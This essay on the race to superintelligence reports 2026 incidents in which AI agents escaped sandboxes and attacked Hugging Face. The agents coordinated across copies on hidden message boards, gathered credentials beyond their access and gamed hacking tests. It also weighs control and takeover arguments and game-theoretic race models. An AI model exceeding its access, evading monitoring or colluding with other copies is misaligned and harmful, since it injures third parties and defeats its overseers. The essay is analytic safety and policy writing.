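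That makes safeguards especially important, and the July incident is mixed evidence about them. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. However, OpenAI had not applied its best safeguards to these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold in the set-up that ordinary ChatGPT customers use.

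These numbers are encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimates knowing what had happened, and its monitors might do worse against an attack that looked different. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked whether developers' fixes address the root causes of such behaviour. METR also wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

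A good safety case is still worth having because it requires developers to state their assumptions, which outsiders can then challenge. But it applies to one model with certain safeguards in a certain setting, and developers have to redo it when any of these changes. By contrast, once physicists had checked the calculation that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, it covered every bomb they were likely to build.

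### Copies and successors

A developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The copies all have the same faults, and if enough of them are running, even a rare fault will show up somewhere.

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins. This isn't a forecast for ordinary use, because the break-ins depended on hacking tests with a faulty set-up. A break-in is also much less serious than a nuclear explosion. But that rate is far above the one-in-a-billion limit for warheads, and it would be intolerable in an AI that could do comparable harm.

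Copies can also cooperate. In July one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own exercises because the results would help the group. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this training led them to cooperate even where it had forbidden contact. Turning them off meant finding every version. OpenAI staff reported that the family of models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version running and stopped it on 29 July.

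No agent in the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents is known to have copied its own model to an outside computer. If a more capable model did so, its builders could no longer stop it by switching off their own machines. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of an AI swarm that could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He estimated that this could be possible in six to twelve months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He used this forecast of capability to argue for a slower pace and stronger safeguards.

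An AI can also help build its successor. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, though no AI yet develops new models entirely by itself. Suppose a model that has learned to cheat writes the graders that score the next model. It might leave open the loopholes it learned to use, and training would then reward the next model for using them too. People could catch this by checking the graders, but if AI made research much faster, they would have less time to do so.

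### Danger before anyone decides to use it

OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack. The trouble began in training. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files from the internet and tried and failed to get around the block on internet access. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether other agents had a missing file. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this.

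On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI's staff traced it to a hacking test and an improvised message board, but the people on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. A week later, the agents overloaded the server they were using. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents running on a model that had trained during those weeks set up a new board. OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face attack only after it was over.

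Nuclear weapons research was also dangerous inside the laboratory. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, two physicists at Los Alamos, died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946. But each accident released a burst of radiation in one room, and the core stayed in that room.

A nuclear weapon can deter enemies while it sits in a silo or a submarine, and a president can decide never to use it. An AI model's owner has to run it to gain anything from it, or even to learn what it can do. A model stored on a disk is harmless, and OpenAI did eventually lock this one away, but a stored model does no research, designs no weapons and finds no flaws in software. Even training a model by reinforcement learning involves letting it act and scoring the results.

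With AI, then, possession is hard to separate from use. A government could not build ASI as insurance, study it safely, and only then decide whether to risk using it, because much of the risk would come from building and studying it. A law that applied only when a company released a model would also have come too late to help Hugging Face. AISI similarly concluded from its own tests that capable agents can cause harm inside a research organisation without anyone deliberately misusing them.

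### A less alarming reading

Human mistakes explain much of what happened in 2026. Anthropic and its contractor left a connection open, AISI misconfigured some of its tasks, and OpenAI missed several warnings. All three turned off safeguards that apply to ordinary users to measure what the models could do. OpenAI called what happened in July an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their tasks. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents it launched joined the message board.

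The agents were also working on tasks that people had set. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. An employee who helped Hugging Face investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

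There is also positive evidence. Of the Anthropic models in the three incidents, the newest was the one that stopped, though Anthropic cautions that three cases are not an experiment. In a system card published in September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". In an August 2026 study, AI systems assigned to do research fixed all ten of their target failures, which suggests AI could speed up safety work as well as the development of new models. But the "low" rating is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and the study's target failures could include only faults that somebody already knew about.

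Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a theory to explain these facts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while people and institutions adapt. They distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, and that people decide how much access to give it. They also argue that a system that takes instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They accept that models may behave deceptively, but treat this as an engineering problem that calls for better testing, monitoring, and limits on what a system can access.

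The AISI and Anthropic cases fit this account well, because ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the trouble. The July attack fits less well, because OpenAI had limited what its agents could reach, and they gave themselves more access than anyone had granted. Some stopped working on their exercises and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. An assigned task was enough to lead them to seek power, even though they were not seeking it for its own sake.

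### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

The incidents show that present systems sometimes exceed their authorised scope and that their builders may not notice for weeks, but not that ASI would be uncontrollable. Once OpenAI and AISI understood what was happening, they could stop it, and AISI needed only about an hour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls these events a "significant loss of control", but the loss was not the lasting kind, in which developers can no longer correct or stop a system.

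Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers grow AI models rather than design them, and training for one result, they argue, produces drives that match it only loosely. Natural selection favoured humans who had many surviving children, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and use contraception. An ASI's drives could end up just as far from what its developers wanted.

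Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere. An ASI with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to take control, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would succeed, even though nobody can say how. A beginner can likewise be sure of losing to a chess champion without foreseeing the moves. Developers could practise only on systems too weak to defeat them. Their methods would then have to work the first time on a system that could defeat them, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

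Critics reply that training is much more precise than evolution. Developers can look at what a model does, change the scoring and train it again, whereas no one oversaw evolution and corrected what animals wanted. A model with slightly wrong goals might be annoying or unfair without trying to remove humanity. Models may also not become dangerous suddenly. If capability grows gradually, developers can test each model and use it to help check the next one.

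This last reply depends on how fast AI improves. Small steps give people time to learn, but an intelligence explosion might compress those steps into a few months. Rendall and colleagues take such an explosion seriously, but they list David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025) among the strongest arguments against it. Thorstad, a philosopher, points out that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances, so smarter researchers won't necessarily make progress ever faster.

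Using each model to check the next also works only while people can tell whether the checks are honest. A researcher at a leading AI company told Axios that if models become smarter than their makers, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. He thinks superhuman general AI would be "inherently uncontrollable", because people cannot control what they can neither understand nor predict. Such a system might think hundreds of times faster than its supervisors. Even if it tried to do what people wanted, they would hand it more and more decisions, because their own would be slower and worse. He thinks people would end up either giving the system power or having it take power from them.

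"Inherently" is hard to defend, because people control many things they can't predict in detail. Anyone can switch off a chess program, for example, without being able to foresee its every move. Aguirre could correctly answer that the program has no other abilities it could use to prevent this. But then the danger depends on what a system can do and what it is connected to, and its builders have some choice about both. Aguirre accepts this when he recommends what he calls Tool AI, systems that may be very capable but never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

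That alternative is of limited use to someone who wants a decisive advantage. The usual route to one, an intelligence explosion followed by a military build-up, requires a system that combines the three properties Aguirre would keep apart. A government could build a more limited system that is easier to control, but would have less reason to expect dominance from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain than the evidence allows. They extrapolate from systems that people can still stop to one that nobody has built, and each step of their argument is open to dispute. But premise 4 is also a claim about a system that doesn't exist yet. A defender of racing has to show that the builders of ASI would control it, and evidence that they can stop today's agents isn't enough.

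## How a shared loss of control changes the logic of the race

Nobody knows how likely the builders of ASI are to lose control of it, but a government could still decide to race. It might accept a risk of disaster if it thought a rival would otherwise take the same risk and win. A simple calculation shows when this reasoning works.

Suppose two countries could build ASI. For the government making the decision, building it first and keeping control is worth 1, and seeing the rival do so is worth 0. If neither country builds it, the outcome is worth *S*, between 0 and 1. Any builder loses control with probability *p*, and losing control causes a catastrophe worth −*C* to both countries. If the government waits, its rival builds with probability *q*. Assume for now that the government finishes first if it races.

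Racing is worth (1−*p*) − *pC*. Waiting is worth (1−*q*)*S* − *qpC*, because the rival may build ASI and lose control of it too. So racing pays when

$$(1-p) - pC > (1-q)S - qpC$$

Let *C* be 10 and *S* be 0.5. If the risk of losing control is 10%, racing is worth −0.1 and waiting is worth 0.5 − 1.5*q*, so racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than 40% likely to build. If the risk is 30%, that threshold rises to 80%. The more dangerous the technology is, the more confident a government has to be that its rival will build before racing makes sense.

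The atomic bomb was close to the case where *p* is zero. Countries could use the bomb or fight a war over it, but once physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, building one did not by itself risk destroying everybody. When *p* is zero, racing is worth 1, which is more than waiting can be worth.

If the rival is certain to build ASI (*q* = 1), waiting is worth −*pC* and racing is worth (1−*p*) − *pC*. The catastrophe term is the same in both cases, so racing is better than waiting unless loss of control is certain. A government should therefore race even at a 90% risk of losing control, whether the catastrophe would be a bad recession or human extinction.

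The argument for racing therefore depends entirely on the inevitability premise, which has to be almost certain. If *C* is 1,000 and the risk is 10%, racing is better than waiting only if the rival is more than 99.1% likely to build, so even a 1% chance that the rival would hold back makes waiting better.

The catastrophe term also cancels only if both builders are equally likely to lose control. Suppose a government that races has a 20% risk of losing control, while its rival would have a 10% risk if it built without competition. With *C* at 10, racing is worth −1.2 and waiting is worth −1, so the government should let the rival win even though the rival is certain to build. If the government is the more careful builder, the difference in risk favours racing.

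Finally, a government that races may not finish first. Suppose racing makes the rival race too and gives each side an even chance of winning. At a 10% risk of losing control, racing is then worthwhile only if the rival was more than 70% likely to build AGI even if the government held back. The threshold would be 40% if the government were sure to win.

### Trading safety for speed

Developers partly choose their own risk of losing control, because they can skip testing to move faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if the team wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Complete safety therefore lowers a team's score by one unit of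 capability.

A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If enmity is 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team, Δ, divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

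$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

The leader is as careful as it can be without tempting the second team to overtake it. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.3, which would give it almost a 30% chance of a prize worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.3, so it has nothing to gain from overtaking. If enmity were 1, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

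This supports Amodei's case for a long lead, since the leader in the model does use its lead to improve safety. But halving the enmity would improve the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead. A country that lengthens its lead while promising lasting military superiority may therefore increase enmity enough to cancel the safety benefit of the extra time.

Enmity measures how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds a disaster. In the worked example, where a rival's victory is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −10, enmity is only about 0.09, so a lead of that size would be enough for complete safety. The model's most alarming results occur when teams fear defeat almost as much as disaster.

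Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams usually make the race more dangerous. If enmity is 1, the teams' capabilities range from 0 to 1, and no team knows how capable anyone is, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than taking risks. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

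Their most surprising finding is that information can make the race more dangerous, which is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams in the same case, full knowledge of both teams' capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because teams that discover they are close together have a strong reason to reduce safety precautions. But this result only concerns information about how close a rival is to winning. The model doesn't include promises to stop, so it doesn't show what happens when a team learns that a rival has kept one.

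### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds this structure in the familiar argument that if we don't build AGI, someone worse will.

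Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the possible outcomes as supporters of racing see them. If both governments hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A government therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

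They then revise these numbers to reflect their own view. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because racing makes catastrophes more likely, and the value of racing alone to 3, because they doubt the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

Even with the revised numbers, a government unsure of its rival should race, because racing is better if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back. Holding back is the better response to a rival that holds back only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would bring further benefits, which might be enough to make mutual restraint worth more.

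Katzke and Futerman think mutual restraint is worth far more than racing alone. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and to defect only if the other defects. Their payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 10 each | Government 0, rival 2 |
| **Government races** | Government 2, rival 0 | 1 each |

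The published table makes sense only if the second number in each pair is the payoff for the player whose choices are listed down the side. If that player's payoff came first, as is usual, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

If the rival holds back, the government gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If the rival races, the government gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Each government has to convince the other that it will hold back.

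With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever the rival is more than one-ninth likely to hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect monitoring could be enough to sustain an agreement. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each government would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. The 10 is illustrative and reflects Katzke and Futerman's view that even a government that raced alone would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

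A government might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to develop ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build ASI, because 10% is less than 20%.

That decision depends on treating domination by China as no better than extinction. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and leaving aside any benefits of winning, waiting becomes the better choice once extinction is more than about 2.25 times as bad as domination. Arthur Compton, who said he would rather accept Nazi rule than risk ending humanity, would presumably have waited. Under the same assumptions, even a government that considers the two outcomes equally bad would wait if it thought China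 less than 10% likely to build.

The worked example can be a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on the risk. With *C* at 10 and *S* at 0.5, if the risk is below about 4.5%, the government does better by racing whether its rival is certain to wait or certain to build, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 4.5%, it would rather wait if its rival will, which makes the game a trust dilemma. If *C* is 100, the dividing line falls to about 0.5%. Two people can therefore disagree about which game the United States and China are playing simply because they disagree about how dangerous ASI is.

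### The suicide region

A larger catastrophe makes restraint more attractive in a trust dilemma, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't deter developers once a race is under way. In the simplest version of Tan's model, two developers decide whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if its AGI is safe, takes the whole prize *V*. If its AGI is unsafe, both developers suffer the catastrophe.

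In the notation of the worked example, the leader expects (1−*p*)*V* − *pC* − *I*, while the follower expects −*pC*. A developer prefers to lead as soon as the first amount exceeds the second. Since −*pC* is in both, it cancels, and the developer deploys when

$$V > \frac{I}{1-p}$$

But deploying has a positive expected value only when

$$V > \frac{I + pC}{1-p}$$

Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A developer in this region expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose even more if its rival goes first. If *I* is 1, *p* is 10% and *C* is 100, the developer deploys once the prize is worth more than about 1.1, but breaks even only at 12.2. Raising *C* to 1,000 moves the break-even point to about 112 and leaves the deployment threshold at 1.1, so a larger catastrophe widens the suicide region without making developers more cautious.

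Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that attacks first also risks a catastrophe, because its enemy may have enough weapons left to retaliate. But if it holds its fire, it survives, and waiting is worth 0 instead of −*pC*. Let *p* now be the chance that a first strike fails to destroy the enemy's arsenal. Attacking pays only when

$$V > \frac{I + pC}{1-p}$$

This is the same expression as the one for the AGI break-even point. The cost of catastrophe no longer cancels, so a more destructive war requires a larger prize to justify starting it. With the same numbers, the prize would have to exceed 12.2 when *C* is 100 and about 112 when *C* is 1,000.

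Fear of nuclear war can therefore restrain even a government that cares only about itself. In Tan's version of the AGI race, fear does not restrain a developer in this way, because a developer that waits is as exposed to its rival's mistakes as it would be to its own.

Fear of a catastrophe can even speed developers up if they believe they are more careful than their rivals. A developer that thinks its own risk is five percentage points lower sees an extra benefit of 0.05 × *C* in going first. If *C* is 100, that benefit is 5, which exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the developer would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". The people who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to race, as long as they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reasoned this way, but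 they can't all be right that they are more careful than the others.

He also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself. It might convince developers that *C* is larger than they had thought, but *C* has no effect on when they deploy. Developers who believed they were safer than their rivals would hurry even more.

Tan's remedies change what developers gain and lose. One is to share the prize with the loser. If each developer received half, neither would gain by being first. In the example above, with *C* at 100, the loser's share would have to be about 48% to make developers wait as long as they should.

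Another remedy is to require each developer to post a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's model the deposit would have to be twice *C*, because the catastrophe harms both developers. He accepts that nobody could post a deposit to cover human extinction, but thinks a smaller one would still discourage unsafe deployment. But a developer might willingly forfeit the deposit to gain lasting dominance.

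### When restraint is in a country's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards ASI or pause to make it as safe as possible. A state that races is more likely to finish first, but if it does, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure in light of surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses cannot cause a catastrophe, but it may still suffer one caused by its rival.

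The states' choices depend mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. The size of the leader's lead, the winner's advantage over the loser, and uncertainty about the technology also matter. Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds":

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race |
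| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability strongly affect who wins. According to the paper's formulas, both states race if *C*, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between these values they are in a trust dilemma, in which each state would pause only if it trusted its rival to pause too.

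These thresholds fall when the outcome is less predictable, because cutting corners is then less likely to bring victory and so less tempting. If the uncertainty in the model doubles, mutual restraint becomes possible at about 0.8, and both states pause above about 2.2. A smaller advantage for the winner also helps, because losing is less frightening.

A lead can make the safest outcome, in which both states pause, easier to reach, but it can also encourage the laggard to race. Suppose one state is far enough ahead that it would probably win even if it paused and the laggard raced. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* is above about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to win. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to build a lead and then use it to improve safety, because the plan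 may work for the leader and still leave a rival taking risks to catch up. Above 3.6, both states pause.

The pause that Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium is less drastic than a ban. In their equations, if two evenly matched states both pause, each still has an even chance of winning the race safely. Their model therefore supports slow and careful development more directly than giving up ASI. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Its authors include Aguirre and Dung, who had already argued against racing, and two people from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

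In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation accept more of the premise that AGI is inevitable, but still find conditions for restraint. Their basic model treats it as certain that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks and produces a more dangerous AGI.

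If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived danger of hurrying, both countries are likely to accelerate, even though both might be better off going slowly. If the perceived danger is greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable because each country prefers to keep to it as long as the other does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by another RAND author, likewise found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

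### Why the models disagree

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying its AGI if the developer waits. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival would wait too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the earlier example, with *C* at 100, the smallest prize that would lead the developer to deploy doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. With *C* at 1,000, it rises to 12.2.

Tan defends his assumption by distinguishing between two stages of a race. He thinks the RAND model describes the start, when countries can still choose whether to race, whereas his own describes the end, when developers are already racing and expect their rivals to accelerate. His assumption is reasonable if AGI is nearly ready and each developer knows that the other can deploy it, but it's less convincing for governments deciding whether to start a crash programme.

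Racing can also provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no government is ever in that situation. If they are right, the government partly controls *q*, and treating it as fixed makes racing look better than it is.

The same assumption matters in the nuclear case. If a country were sure that its enemy was about to attack, it could no longer survive by waiting and might have reason to strike first. Nuclear deterrence gives each country a reason to expect the other to wait, but AGI developers don't yet have a similar reason. Tan's warning is therefore serious even if he is wrong to treat the rival's choice as settled.

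Another disagreement is whether waiting makes a catastrophe less likely. In Tan's comparison it doesn't, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if two evenly matched states both race. If one pauses, the chance falls to about 12%, because the pausing state still has about an 18% chance of finishing first with a safe system. If the catastrophe is bad enough, this small reduction is enough to make a state in the model pause even when its rival is certain to race.

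Abraham and colleagues use their model to make a similar point about the premise that AGI is inevitable. Even if someone is certain to build AGI, how dangerous it is may still depend on how fast countries go. Countries could ignore the catastrophe entirely when deciding whether to race only if the level of danger were inevitable too.

Whether slower development would be safer in practice depends on what people do with the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and eventually to use them in the research, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too. Both could be true, but even if some AI progress helps safety research, the fastest possible progress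 may not help it most.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than either of these assumptions. In the models by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, both countries have the same view of the danger, but real governments may disagree. In the worked example, a government that puts the risk of losing control at 1% will race even if it is sure that its rival would wait. A rival that puts the risk at 20% would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that the confident government will build ASI anyway. If the rival can finish first, and would be no more likely to lose control, it should race too. One overconfident government can therefore start a race that a more worried government would have avoided.

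Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about AI is growing, citing a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future and the declaration that 28 countries signed that year at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. We can't tell from either what an American or Chinese leader would decide when ASI seemed within reach. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate based on "common knowledge" of the risks. This means that each government is afraid, knows that the other is afraid, and knows that the other knows this. Sincere American warnings about AI won't help much if Chinese leaders think they are a trick to slow China down.

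## Whether competitors stop when control is in doubt

Many people who favour racing promise to stop in time. They want to build a lead, slow down as AI becomes dangerous, and use the lead to work on safety, as Amodei proposes for the democracies. The plan works only if developers keep that promise when they are ahead and frightened but a rival is close behind. Nobody has faced quite that situation. But the makers of nuclear weapons had chances to stop when their reason for racing disappeared or the danger became clear, and AI companies had several such chances in 2026.

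### Los Alamos without a German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British mission at Los Alamos in early 1944. He thought only the threat of retaliation would keep Germany from using an atomic bomb if it had one. He explained in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that he never meant the Allies to drop theirs, even on Germany.

In March 1944 Rotblat heard an American general remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, according to The Independent. The general was Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves testified ten years later that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start. Rotblat stayed on the project, unhappily, because he could not be sure that German scientists wouldn't find a shortcut to a bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, and he left before Christmas.

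Officials made it hard for anyone to follow Rotblat out of the project. They showed James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of spying. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) recounts that they also forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat later described why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work and thought any argument about using it could wait until after the test. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the Trinity test.

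Ending the war with Japan was a serious but new reason to continue. The laboratories, factories and staff already existed, so nobody had to persuade the government to start a bomb project to defeat Japan, and anyone who wanted to stop had to make the case for stopping.

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of other countries. The scientists warned that the United States would lose the trust it needed to prevent an arms race if it used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. But ten days earlier, a committee of senior officials had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Four scientists who advised that committee, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could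 think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the race with Einstein's letter, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the terms of surrender and had refused them. The petition had about seventy signers and was dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. Groves's office held it until 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it. The scientists had been indispensable in getting the project started, but once they had built the bomb, the government no longer needed their agreement.

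### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 gave the United States a real nuclear rival. Edward Teller and others wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. In October, all eight members at the meeting opposed the crash programme.

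Six of them thought that nobody should ever build such a weapon. They wrote that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own. They also didn't think coming second would be a disaster, because if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its many atomic bombs. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon.

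Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes. By one official's later account, he apparently asked only about the inevitability premise, namely whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. In that account, when Truman heard that they could, he said that in that case the United States had no choice.

Soviet physicists had already begun work on a hydrogen bomb, so Truman was right about his rival. But Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later studied the decision and argued that the United States could have waited. Even if the Soviets had tested first, he thought, American scientists would have caught up quickly. The committee had made much the same argument at the time, without York's hindsight.

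Oppenheimer's opposition faded for a different reason. In 1949 nobody knew how to make a full-scale hydrogen bomb work, which made the bomb easier to oppose. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked certain to work. Oppenheimer told a security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards.

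In 1944 and 1949, the builders doubted that anyone needed the weapon or should use it, but they did not expect it to escape their control. The nuclear record therefore shows how a project can continue after its justification is gone, but not what builders do when their creation might escape their control and harm them. That danger gives AI developers a more selfish reason to stop.

### A pledge that depends on the lead

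Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause developing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can defend this change. If it stops and they don't, they will set the standards for everyone, and the world may be no safer. But the change also makes the company least committed to stopping when the race is close, which is when the pressure to skip precautions is greatest. The model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the same behaviour, since the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

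*Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent?* argues that Anthropic had already given up an earlier commitment not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. People disagree about whether Anthropic ever firmly made that commitment. The 2023 pledge was in writing and lasted about two and a half years.

### The pauses of summer and autumn

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It eventually had at least 1,171 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down, but they didn't yet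 ask anyone to do so.

Szilard's petition circulated in secret among people who could have gone to prison for publishing it. The AI employees could speak openly, and some signers ran research at their companies. That gave them much more influence than the Chicago scientists had, though they still had no vote on what their companies trained.

OpenAI paused first. After discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety. The reinforcement-learning pause lasted about two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, but on 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations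 and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

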